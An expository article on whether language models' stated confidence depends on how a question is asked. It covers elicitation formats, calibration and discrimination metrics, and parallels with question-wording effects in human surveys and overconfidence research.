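# Does an AI system's stated confidence depend on how the question is asked?

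## Stated confidence and how it is measured

Stated confidence is how sure a language model says it is of something, in numbers or in words. Developers use it to decide when an automated system should hand a question over to a person, and researchers compare it with what the model actually gets right. There are several ways to ask for it. Take the fact that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. A researcher might ask the model for:

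- a bare number: the probability, in percent, that Fincher directed the film
- a verbal label, picked from a list that runs from "certain" to "no idea"
- a bet: name the director and gain one point if the name is right, lose two if it is wrong, or pass and score nothing
- a paragraph about how the film came to be made, with freedom to hedge

In *terse elicitation*, the researcher asks for a short answer with a confidence attached, given as a number or a label. In *discursive elicitation*, the researcher asks for a paragraph and infers confidence from the prose, mostly from its *hedges*, words such as "probably" that mark uncertainty. In the bet, the researcher infers confidence from a choice, since naming the director pays on average only for someone more than two-thirds sure.

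If the model has a single degree of confidence in this fact, the four replies should roughly agree, but often they don't. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found that numbers, labels and bets on the same questions barely correlated. A confidence report therefore depends partly on the *question form*, meaning everything about a question except the fact it asks about.

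### Models, prompts and templates

A language model is a statistical function that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To generate text, software picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the example of "Who directed *Fight Club*?", after which the software may pick "David" and then "Fincher".

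The prompt is the text that someone gives the model. Chat models wrap it in a chat template, a fixed layout with a user's turn for the question and an assistant's turn where the reply starts. The models receive all of this as one string of tokens, but the layout still affects their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that chat models show more confidence in an answer when it is in their own turn than when the same answer is in the user's turn.

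Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the replies that people prefer. This can distort the model's confidence, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on whatever earns the most reward. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that the probabilities of their post-trained models matched accuracy less closely, and that flattening all the probabilities by the same factor corrected most of the mismatch. Some post-training now trains stated confidence directly, using constructed examples of suitable confidence or rewards for reliable estimates, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*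 (2026) describes. The number that a current model states may therefore partly reflect direct training in stating numbers.

### Three signals of confidence

Researchers can measure **stated confidence** just by asking the model for it. A typical request, from *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), follows the model's answer and asks for the probability that the answer is correct, with "no other words or explanation". Labels and hedges must also be converted into numbers, and words correspond only loosely to probabilities. People use and understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, according to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025).

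**Token probability** is the probability that the model assigns to the words of an answer. The researcher reads it from the model's output and doesn't need to ask about confidence at all. Since a long answer multiplies many probabilities together and ends up with a tiny product, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean over the answer's tokens. There is another difficulty, which Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*: these are probabilities of wordings. "David Fincher", "It was Fincher" and "Fincher directed it" all make the same claim, and they split the probability between them. One way round this is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and compute

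$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

from the probabilities of those two words. Researchers usually write this quantity as P(True). It involves a question about correctness, but the model never states a degree of confidence.

**Sampling agreement** is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If 95 of 100 runs name Fincher, the agreement is 95%. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, the agreement for Fincher is 40%. A model can be consistently wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of two models on 100 trivia questions, drawing three extra answers per question. All the extra answers agreed with the error in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

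Stated confidence is popular in large part because it is practical. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that it takes one run and requires only the model's text, whereas sampling agreement takes one run per sample and token probability requires access to the probabilities.

The signals can differ widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that, on the same questions, average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. In that test, stated confidence was clearly the worst guide to how often the models were right. The test does not show which signal, if any, reflects a belief. Keeling and Street think it quite possible that models have degrees of belief and that none of these techniques track them.

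### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score should have two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a calibrated system makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence and gets 80 of them right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

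The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with 90% stated confidence, and seven are right. All ten fall into one bin with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the difference, 0.20.

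Researchers mostly report discrimination as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The ten answers above form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

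The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Here the confidence differs from the outcome by 0.1 for seven answers and by 0.9 for three, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25.

Now keep the ten answers and change only the confidence that goes with them:

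| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% for all ten | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% for the seven right, 80% for the three wrong | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The model in the middle row always states its average accuracy, so it has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The model in the bottom row has the worst calibration of the three, but its confidence would let someone find every error.

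A pattern close to the middle row occurs in real data. Ghosh and colleagues compared the signals on 842 questions, using small open models of up to 7 billion parameters. After recalibration, stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but it achieved this by staying close to the average accuracy. Sampling agreement separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well on their measure and had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

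Newer and much larger models can have the same problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing an author's age and found that stated confidence depended much more on the model than on the item. Average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 across models. Within a model, confidence was a poor guide to correctness. Claude Fable 5 had a weak positive correlation (0.12), GPT-5.6 Sol had no detectable correlation, and three others were more confident when they were wrong.

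AUROC is also limited, because an estimator can score well on a mixed set of questions by telling easy questions from hard ones, without assessing the particular answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated an estimator that used only the difficulty of each question and ignored the answer. It scored an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

### Early history, 2022 to 2023

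Ulmer and colleagues date the earliest papers on asking language models for their confidence to 2022. That year Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied P(True) and P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question before it proposes one. They read both from the model's outputs. They had also tried training a model to state its confidence in words, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, but stopped when early experiments showed no major gain. Lin and colleagues succeeded in 2022 by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, using its own accuracy on each type of question as the target. On questions with several correct answers, the stated confidence had a better Brier score than the answer's token probability (0.22 against 0.37). On multiplication and division, its score was worse (0.16 against 0.10).

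A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked models to state their confidence without fine-tuning them first. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, often with half the ECE. Most of these models did not expose their token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten samples per question. For those models, the study therefore compared stated confidence with agreement among samples.

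*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. Stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and GPT-4's AUROC averaged only 0.63 over eight datasets. On one set of school maths problems, GPT-4 stated 100% confidence every time and was right 93.6% of the time. This gave it an excellent ECE of 0.064, but its confidence was no help in finding the errors because it was the same for every answer.

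Results have since improved, at least on trivia. Meyer and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 for stated confidence in two model families, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement among samples. Ghosh and colleagues had found that agreement did better, so neither signal is better in general.

### When a changed report is an artifact

If a model reports 95% confidence for one form of a question and 70% for another, the two reports don't necessarily contradict each other. A *form artifact* is a change in reported confidence that comes only from the form of the question. Three checks help to tell whether a change is a form artifact.

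P(True) is a model's confidence that a given answer is correct, for example that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. P(IK) is its confidence that it could name the director itself. The two can differ because a model might well recognise the right name without being able to produce it.

Changing how a question is asked can also change the information the model has. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, rose when the prompt included relevant source material or a useful hint, as it should. A list of answer options also adds information, because it rules out other answers. Reasoning written out before the answer is harder to classify, because it gives the model more text to work from but no new facts from outside.

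Whether a respondent should answer depends on the stakes as well as their confidence. In the bet above, answering is worthwhile for anyone more than two-thirds sure. If the penalty rises from two points to nine, it is worthwhile only for someone more than 90% sure. A respondent who is 80% sure should therefore answer under the smaller penalty and pass under the larger one, even though their confidence hasn't changed.

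If any check fails, the changed report may be perfectly reasonable. If all three hold and the report still moves by more than it does when someone repeats the identical question, the form is responsible. (The repeat matters because text generation is partly random, and the same prompt can return different numbers.)

The cleanest experiments also hold the answer fixed. Xia and colleagues define confidence as robust if, for the same question and answer, it differs by no more than a small tolerance between two equivalent prompts. When Meyer and colleagues asked again about fixed answers using equivalent prompts, the confidence scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. These shifts are modest, but with a cut-off at 0.8 they flipped 4% to 9% of decisions, such as whether a system would send an answer to a human reviewer.

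### Level, order and spread

An average change of 0.08 could mean several things. In the mildest case, a new wording shifts only the *level* of confidence, for example by turning every 90% into 80%. In the ten-answer example, this would lower the ECE from 0.20 to 0.10 and leave the AUROC unchanged. Someone who knows which wording produced the numbers can correct for such a shift.

A change in *order* is worse than a change in level. If answer A ranks above answer B under one wording and below it under another, no rescaling can reconcile the two. Kim and Kang found both changes in token probability. They took answers from five open models on four datasets, held each answer and its correctness fixed, and varied only the text before the answer. Moving from the plain question to the prompt that had originally produced the answer raised the average token probability from 0.15 to 0.73, partly because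 a prompt tends to give a higher probability to the answer it generated. The AUROC also rose, from 0.57 to 0.76, and it went up in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the order had changed as well as the level. These results don't show that stated confidence is unstable in the same way, but they do mean that token probability can't serve as a fixed standard for judging it.

Finally, the *spread* can collapse, so that nearly every report has the same value. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that the three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of each model's reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 on 68% of items, and was right on 79% of those. This is a *ceiling effect*, in which reports crowd at the top of the scale and differences between them carry little information. The reports still partly separate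 right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88, because the occasional lower number tends to mark a wrong answer. The crowding also makes it hard to judge whether confidence is stable across question forms. If two forms both produce 95 or 100 nearly every time, their averages will be close even if the few lower numbers fall on different answers.

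## Question-form effects in surveys of people and of models

Survey researchers have experimented with question form since the 1940s. Their main tool is the *split-ballot experiment*, in which a random half of the respondents get one version of a question and the rest get another. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold much the same views. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the question.

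The classic example is an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* gives one version of the question as whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other as whether it should forbid them. Answering "no" to the first should mean the same as answering "yes" to the second, but according to CBS News, 75% of Americans would "not allow" such speeches and only 54% would "forbid" them. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the comparison in the 1970s and found the gap again.

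Rugg thought the word "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties easier to see. He may have been right, but the percentages can't confirm it. Some respondents may have taken "not allow" to mean withholding official approval and "forbid" to mean punishing the speakers. For them, the two wordings were different questions, so the gap isn't an artifact of question form. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher has to know at which stage of answering the wording made a difference.

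### Four stages of answering

*The Psychology of Survey Response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) divides the process of answering a survey question into comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. The form of a question can affect each stage.

In comprehension, the respondent works out what the question means and what sort of answer would be acceptable. People rely on the habits of conversation, including the expectation that each reply should add something new. Schaeffer and Presser (2003), in *The Science of Asking Questions*, describe how this expectation can change the meaning of a question about life as a whole, even when its wording stays the same. People who have just rated their marriage may take the question to be about the other parts of their life, because they have already reported on the marriage.

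Retrieval brings relevant information to mind. In a 1986 study that Schaeffer and Presser cite, many respondents chose the invention of the computer as an important social change when it appeared on a list, but few mentioned it when they answered in their own words. The list may have reminded them of computers. It may also have shown them that an invention counts as a social change, which would be an effect on comprehension.

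In judgment, the respondent combines what came to mind into an opinion or an estimate. A respondent asked how often they saw a doctor last year might count the visits, multiply a monthly rate by twelve, or guess. Such estimates cluster at round numbers, such as multiples of 5 and 10.

Finally, the respondent has to turn the judgment into one of the answers on offer. This is hardest for people whose opinion lies near the border between two points on a scale. *Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009) cites evidence that such people are more likely to switch between those points when asked again. Respondents may also change an answer that would embarrass them. When researchers checked survey answers against turnout records, they found many more non-voters who said they had voted than voters who said they hadn't.

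A changed answer means different things depending on the stage at which the change arose. If the wording changed comprehension, the respondent answered a different question, and the change is not a form artifact. If it changed retrieval or judgment, the respondent understood the question the same way but thought of different things or combined them differently. Only a change at the response stage can alter the answer while leaving the opinion exactly as it was. The stages overlap in practice, though, and an experiment that records only final answers often can't separate them.

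### Scales, lists and "don't know"

The numbers on a scale can change how people read it. In 1991 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues reported an experiment in which German adults rated how successful they had been in life. Everyone used an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", but the points were numbered 0 to 10 for some respondents and −5 to +5 for others. On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% chose a point from 0 to 5, while only 13% chose one of the matching points, −5 to 0, on the other scale. Respondents seem to have read "not at all successful" as a lack of success when it was numbered 0 and as outright failure when it was numbered −5. This looks like an effect on comprehension, with the two groups rating themselves on somewhat different questions.

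Lists of options have larger effects, because most people stay within them. In another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, far more respondents chose "crime and violence" as the most important problem facing the country when it was on a list than named it unprompted. Krosnick and Presser suggest that people answering freely left crime out because they thought of it as a local problem. Adding "other" to a list doesn't help much, since respondents rarely use it. If the list omits a problem that many people would have named, even the ranking of the remaining problems can differ between the list and the open question.

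Some people will also give opinions on things they can't know about. Schuman and Presser asked about obscure bills such as the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, and roughly three in ten respondents offered a view. George Bishop and colleagues invented a Public Affairs Act, and about a third of the people they interviewed gave an opinion on whether to repeal it. In both cases, far fewer people gave an opinion when the interviewer first made clear that they could say they had none.

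Some people who do have views choose "don't know" when it is offered, which weakens the case for always offering it. Krosnick and Presser describe a study by Mikael Gilljam and Donald Granberg that asked three questions about building nuclear power plants. The first question offered "don't know", and 15% of respondents chose it. The two later questions didn't offer it, and only 3% and 4% failed to give an opinion. Most of the people who had said "don't know" therefore answered when the option was gone. Their answers to the two later questions correlated moderately with each other and predicted how they voted in a referendum on nuclear power some months later, which would be hard to explain if they had made the answers up.

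### Three explanations

The political scientist Philip Converse proposed in 1964 that many survey answers express no opinion. He studied people who had answered the same questions several times over four years. On some issues their answers switched so irregularly that he modelled the public as two groups, one with firm views and one that answered as if by tossing a coin. Answers from the second group are called *non-attitudes*. Respondents make them up on the spot, perhaps to avoid seeming uninformed.

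John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that most people hold many conflicting opinions on an issue. Someone might think both that speeches against democracy are dangerous and that the government shouldn't police speech. Zaller and Feldman call such thoughts *considerations*. A question brings a few of them to mind, and the respondent gives the answer those few favour on balance. On this account, the word "forbid" affects answers by bringing thoughts about free speech to mind.

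Jon Krosnick explains question-form effects by how much effort respondents make. Answering well takes care at all four stages, and respondents often settle for an answer that is good enough. He calls this *satisficing*, a term he borrowed from Herbert Simon. In the weak form, people go through every stage carelessly and take the first acceptable answer. In the strong form, they skip retrieval and judgment and look for a cue in the wording that points to an answer they could defend. Krosnick expects more satisficing when the task is hard, the respondent is less able, or motivation is low.

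The three accounts make different predictions:

| Explanation | Same person, same question, later | Whose answers depend most on form | Effect of offering "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitudes | Random changes among people without a view, stability among the rest | People who know nothing about the subject | Removes random answers, so the remaining ones are more reliable |
| Sampling of considerations | Answers vary around a personal average | People with conflicting thoughts | Removes some people whose views are real but mixed |
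| Satisficing | Answers vary with the effort made | Less able or less motivated people, especially on hard questions | Gives people an easy way out, so real opinions go missing |

The evidence on "don't know" answers mostly counts against non-attitudes as a general explanation. Krosnick and Presser cite a series of studies in which answers were no more reliable with a "don't know" option than without one. In one experiment, respondents said whether they would pay a randomly varied amount in extra tax for an environmental programme. The amount affected answers just as much without a "don't know" option as with one, whereas it should have mattered less if leaving out the option led people to give meaningless answers. In another study, pre-election polls came closer to the result when interviewers pressed undecided respondents to say which way they leaned.

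The other two accounts are harder to choose between. When researchers ask people why they said "don't know", mixed feelings are among the most common reasons, which fits Zaller and Feldman. But "don't know" also becomes more common towards the end of a questionnaire, when people are presumably tired, which fits Krosnick. It is also more common among people who know little about the subject, as Converse would also expect. Probably all three processes occur, in proportions that depend on the topic. For example, few people have mixed feelings about a fictitious act of Congress, so other processes probably explain most "don't know" answers to questions about one.

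### Format and overconfidence in people

The examples so far have been about opinions, which have no correct answer. Psychologists have found that question form has equally large effects on people's confidence in facts, where we can check whether the confidence is justified.

Studies of people's confidence mostly use two kinds of question. In a two-choice question, the respondent picks one of two answers and states a probability between 50% and 100% that it is right. In an interval question, the respondent gives a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value of some quantity, such as the length of the Nile. *Overconfidence* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) compared the two and found little general overconfidence with two-choice questions but pronounced overconfidence with intervals. The interval result is well established. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008)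 reports that people's 90% intervals contain the correct answer less than half the time.

People appear to judge how much they know fairly well when asked two-choice questions, but poorly when asked to give intervals. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) propose in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* that both results come from the same knowledge. In their account, someone who has to estimate the population of Burma without knowing it recalls a few other Asian countries whose populations they know, and treats those as representative of the continent.

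If respondents have to judge a given interval, such as 25 to 60 million, they can check what share of the countries they recall falls inside it. If one in four does, they would say 25%. This estimate is rough, but on average it is close to the true share, because a random sample is not biased towards having too many or too few countries inside the interval.

If they have to produce an interval themselves, the same sample misleads them. Take someone who recalls three countries and gives the range from the smallest to the largest as an interval that is certain to contain the answer. Burma makes a fourth country. If all four are random draws from the same continent, Burma is as likely as any other to be the smallest or the largest of them, so it falls outside the range half the time. The respondent was 100% sure and has a 50% chance of being right. In general, an interval that spans *n* recalled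 values contains a new one with probability

$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

and even with seven values that is only 75%. Narrower intervals have the same problem. With four recalled values, a 50% interval contains the truth about 34% of the time in Hansson and colleagues' simulations, because a small sample tends to be less spread out than the population and its centre is usually a little off.

Their experiment tested this on 40 students. Half of them, the producers, gave intervals for the populations of countries drawn from a list of 188, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. The other half, the raters, each received one producer's intervals and stated the probability that each interval was correct. The producers were significantly more overconfident than the raters about the same intervals. The raters' average confidence was still about 10 percentage points too high, although the theory had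 predicted almost no error.

Afterwards the raters produced their own intervals and became about as overconfident as the first group. This rules out differences between the people in the two groups as the explanation. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two further experiments in which the overconfidence almost disappeared when participants judged the probability of the same intervals instead of producing them.

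According to the theory, the effect arises at the judgment stage. The respondent understands both questions and draws on the same kind of memory for both, but producing an interval requires a different calculation, which goes wrong with small samples. A respondent may therefore show a large form effect without having changed their mind or been careless.

### How well measures of certainty agree

If people had a settled degree of certainty about an estimate, different ways of asking for it should at least put people in the same order, with the surest on one measure also among the surest on the others. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, tested this on 242 people, who identified the objects in ten scrambled images and then guessed how many they had got right. The participants reported their certainty about that guess in four ways:

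- a rating on a seven-point scale
- a bet of up to one dollar that the guess was within a point of the true score
- a 90% interval
- a set of probabilities for the eleven possible scores

The average correlation between measures was 0.11. Some disagreement is inevitable because all such measures are noisy, but when Li and colleagues simulated rational respondents with a similar amount of noise, the average correlation was 0.46. The academics they asked to predict the results also expected much closer agreement.

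Many of the bets probably reflected caution about money as well as confidence in the guess. A winning bet doubled the stake and a losing one forfeited it, so anyone who wanted to maximise their expected winnings should have bet the whole dollar if they were more than 50% sure, and nothing if they were less sure. About 60% of the participants bet an amount in between.

In a second study, basketball fans predicted the margin in a championship game. The same four measures agreed somewhat better, with an average correlation of 0.20. The rating, the bet and a percentage probability correlated consistently with one another, while intervals were only loosely related to the rest. Li and colleagues think most people have a vague sense of certainty and improvise an answer from it in whatever format they are given.

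Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) dispute this in *Individual differences in overconfidence*. They found a common core of overconfidence that was stable over short and long periods and shared by different kinds of overconfidence, though they agree that correlations between single measures tend to be modest. The two sets of results can be partly reconciled, because weakly related measures can still share a component that becomes visible when researchers combine many of them, even though any one measure is a poor guide to the others.

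Measures of confidence can agree weakly in people as well as in language models, where Ghosh and colleagues found that numbers, labels and bets barely correlated. The comparison is loose, however. Li and colleagues tested whether the same *people* were the surest on each measure, whereas the test on models checked whether the same *questions* received the most confidence. A person might rank questions quite consistently across measures and still use each scale differently from other people.

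### Survey experiments on language models

Machine-learning researchers began testing models for question-form effects in 2023. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) took multiple-choice questions from a Pew Research Center panel survey and altered them in five ways known to change people's answers. They turned neutral questions into ones that invited agreement, asked about forbidding something instead of allowing it, reversed the order of the options, added "don't know" to scales with a middle option, and removed the middle option.

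As controls, they also made three kinds of change that people barely notice, all of them misspellings or scrambled letters. If a model's answers change as much when the question contains typos as when it invites agreement, the invitation to agree may not be the cause.

There were 2,578 pairs of questions, and nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families answered each version 50 times. If 20 of a model's 50 answers say the country has become more united, and 30 say yes when asked "Wouldn't you agree" that it has, the change for that pair is +10. Tjuatja and colleagues averaged these changes over all pairs of a given type and tested whether the average differed from zero.

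No model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's for all five changes, and every model's answers changed in response to at least some of the typos. The largest Llama 2 base model (one without post-training) was the most human-like, but misspellings still changed its answers significantly for three of the five types of question.

The effects of agreement and reversed wording carry over to models to some extent. In the 2023 tests, base models were more likely to react to such changes than versions trained with human feedback. These tests were less controlled than Rugg's, though, because a respondent could reasonably treat some pairs as two different questions. In one allow/forbid pair, the original question described voting as a privilege that the government can limit, and the altered one described it as a fundamental right that should not be forbidden.

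More recently, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) found similar effects when they gave yes/no questions to several open and commercial models in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*. Many of the models answered "yes" more often when the wording sought agreement. The models were particularly vulnerable to antonyms. Many failed to reverse their answers when a word was replaced with its opposite, as when a question asks whether one river is "shorter" rather than "longer" than another. Some of these tendencies were already present before post-training, which did not fully remove them.

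The order and labels of the options also affect models' answers, but differently from people's. In written surveys, people tend to favour options near the top of a list. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter. They then repeated the questions with the answers in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders where there were too many to test.

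A model's A-bias is the average probability it gives "A" minus 1/*k*, the average expected from a model with no letter preference when there are *k* options. A model that gives "A" an average probability of 0.8 on a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.3. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer often chose "A" almost regardless of the question. The bias persisted when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues moved the letter "A" to other positions in the list, so it was a bias toward the letter itself, whereas people favour a position.

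Averaged over all orders of the answer options, the probabilities that base models gave to each option were about equal, even for questions that Americans answer very unevenly, such as whether the respondent has given birth in the past year. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but they were still more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison.

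A language model has no sex, health insurance or children, so it has nothing to retrieve when asked these questions, and its answers are almost literally non-attitudes. This limits how far the result applies to confidence in facts. A model may favor the option labeled "A" when it has no other basis for an answer, but ignore the label when asked who directed a famous film.

**Misspellings** hardly affect people but do affect models, and human feedback seems to have made models more sensitive to them. Tjuatja and colleagues compared base and chat versions of the same models in the 29 cases where a misspelling had a significant effect on both. The effect was larger in the chat version in 23 of those cases, and 81% larger on average. Models may be sensitive to misspellings because a misspelt word reaches them as a different series of tokens, so a change that a human reader overlooks still changes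 the model's input.

People who are confident of their opinions are less affected by changes in wording, as all three explanations of form effects predict. Tjuatja and colleagues found the opposite in models. They measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly its 50 answers were spread over the options. When the models were more uncertain about the original question, their answers were less likely to change significantly when it was reworded. A possible explanation is that answers already close to random stay close to random under a new wording, while a strong preference has more room to weaken.

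Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are far behind current models, so the details of the 2023 studies are out of date. All three studies also measured which answer a model gives, not how sure it says it is. Meyer and colleagues did find modest shifts in stated confidence between equivalent prompts, but their rewordings were not modelled on known human biases.

### Why a similar pattern can have a different cause

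Even when people and models react alike to the form of a question, they may do so through different processes. A similar problem arises in surveys of people alone. *Measurement*, a paper on ageing and self-reports, points out that a difference between older and younger people's answers may reflect a real difference in attitudes, a difference in how the two groups arrive at their answers, or an unknown mixture of the two. A person and a language model presumably differ more than a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old do.

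A person might agree with a survey question out of politeness, or because agreeing takes less thought. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, credits the satisficing and conversational accounts with adding such motivational and social sources of error to the four-stage model. It isn't clear that a language model has anything equivalent. It could say yes more often because questions that begin "Don't you agree" are more often followed by a yes in the text it learned from. It could also have learned to agree in post-training, if people rewarded agreeable replies. Takayama and colleagues found that some of these tendencies are present before post-training, so rewards can't be the whole explanation.

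If models satisfice, giving them more opportunity to reason should help. Krosnick and Presser suggest occasionally asking survey respondents to justify their answers, as one way to make them take more care. Tjuatja and colleagues did something similar by letting models write out their reasoning before answering, and it made little difference. This is weak evidence against satisficing, because the models of 2023 were poor at reasoning compared with those of 2026, and the result might not hold today.

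People's estimates cluster on multiples of 5 and 10 because of the shortcuts they use in estimating, and Xiong and colleagues found that models' stated confidence also clusters on multiples of 5. A model might do this because it estimates roughly, but it might also do it because people write "90%" far more often than "87%". The clustering alone doesn't favour either explanation, so we can't infer from it that the model has a coarse sense of its own certainty. Similarly, if a model gave intervals as narrow as those of the students in Hansson and colleagues' study, that wouldn't show that it bases them on a handful of recalled countries.

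Question-form effects are easier to isolate in models than in people. People remember what they have just said, so survey researchers usually have to compare one group with another, and they can't observe how a particular respondent would have answered the other version. With a model, researchers can ask both versions many times in separate conversations, with nothing carried over, and so separate the effect of form from random variation on every question. They can also test the rival explanations more easily, for example by using the same two forms on facts that the model reliably gets right, on obscure facts, and on invented ones like the Public Affairs Act. If form matters only for the invented facts, the model's confidence reports resemble non-attitudes. If it matters just as much for well-known facts, a lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

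The typo controls belong in such experiments too. Without them, Tjuatja and colleagues could have concluded that a model shared a human bias whenever its answers moved in the human direction. But misspellings, which have little effect on people's answers, often moved the same model's answers as well.

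## Asking for a number, a label or a bet

Researchers can put the same question to a language model several times and change only the format of the reply. Ghosh and colleagues did this with five models from the Qwen2.5 family, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Four had gone through post-training and the fifth was a base model. Each model answered 3,000 questions: trivia about well-known and obscure subjects, short factual questions written to be difficult, and maths problems of varying difficulty. For the resulting 15,000 answers, they asked for confidence in three formats:

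- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels: certain, fairly confident, somewhat unsure, mostly guessing, or no idea
- a bet, in which a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored nothing

The two-thirds threshold for this bet follows from its scoring. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering is worth on average

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-2) = 3p - 2$$

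points. Passing is worth zero, so answering pays only when *p* is above two-thirds. Someone who is 90% sure can expect to gain 0.7 points by answering and should never pass, at least if they want the highest score.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the formats by rank correlation. It is 1 if two formats put the answers in the same order of confidence, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Before running the study they wrote down a pass mark of 0.60 for every pair, and all three pairs missed it by a wide margin:

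| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and bet | −0.069 |
| Label and bet | 0.247 |

The negative figure means that the models were, if anything, slightly more likely to pass on answers they gave higher numbers. They gave 13,121 of the 15,000 answers a number of 90 or more, then passed on 26.8% of those, or about 3,500.

The models' decisions to pass may have been more sensible than the confidence numbers they gave. In a subset of 842 questions that Ghosh and colleagues analysed more closely, the models were right 28% of the time. At that accuracy, answering every question would lose an average of about 1.2 points per question, so it made sense to pass on most of them. But the low accuracy doesn't show that the models passed on the right questions.

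The number and the label are the easiest to compare directly, because both concern the same answer and neither involves stakes. The bet adds stakes, and it yields a probability only if the respondent tries to maximise the score. A cautious respondent might pass at 90% to avoid losing two points, much as people in Li, Hale and Moore's study held back part of their dollar. We don't know whether small language models treat points in a prompt as something to maximise.

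### How much agreement was possible

Some of the disagreement was unavoidable. A bet has only two outcomes, and most of the numbers were near the top of the scale, which limits how high the correlation can be. Suppose, in roughly the study's proportions, that a model rates 88 of 100 answers "high" and 12 "low", and declines to bet on 27. Agreement is highest if all 12 low answers are among those 27. The other 15 are then answers rated high, and the correlation is only 0.61. The real numbers had more than two levels, so the exact limit was different, but 0.60 was a demanding threshold for the bet.

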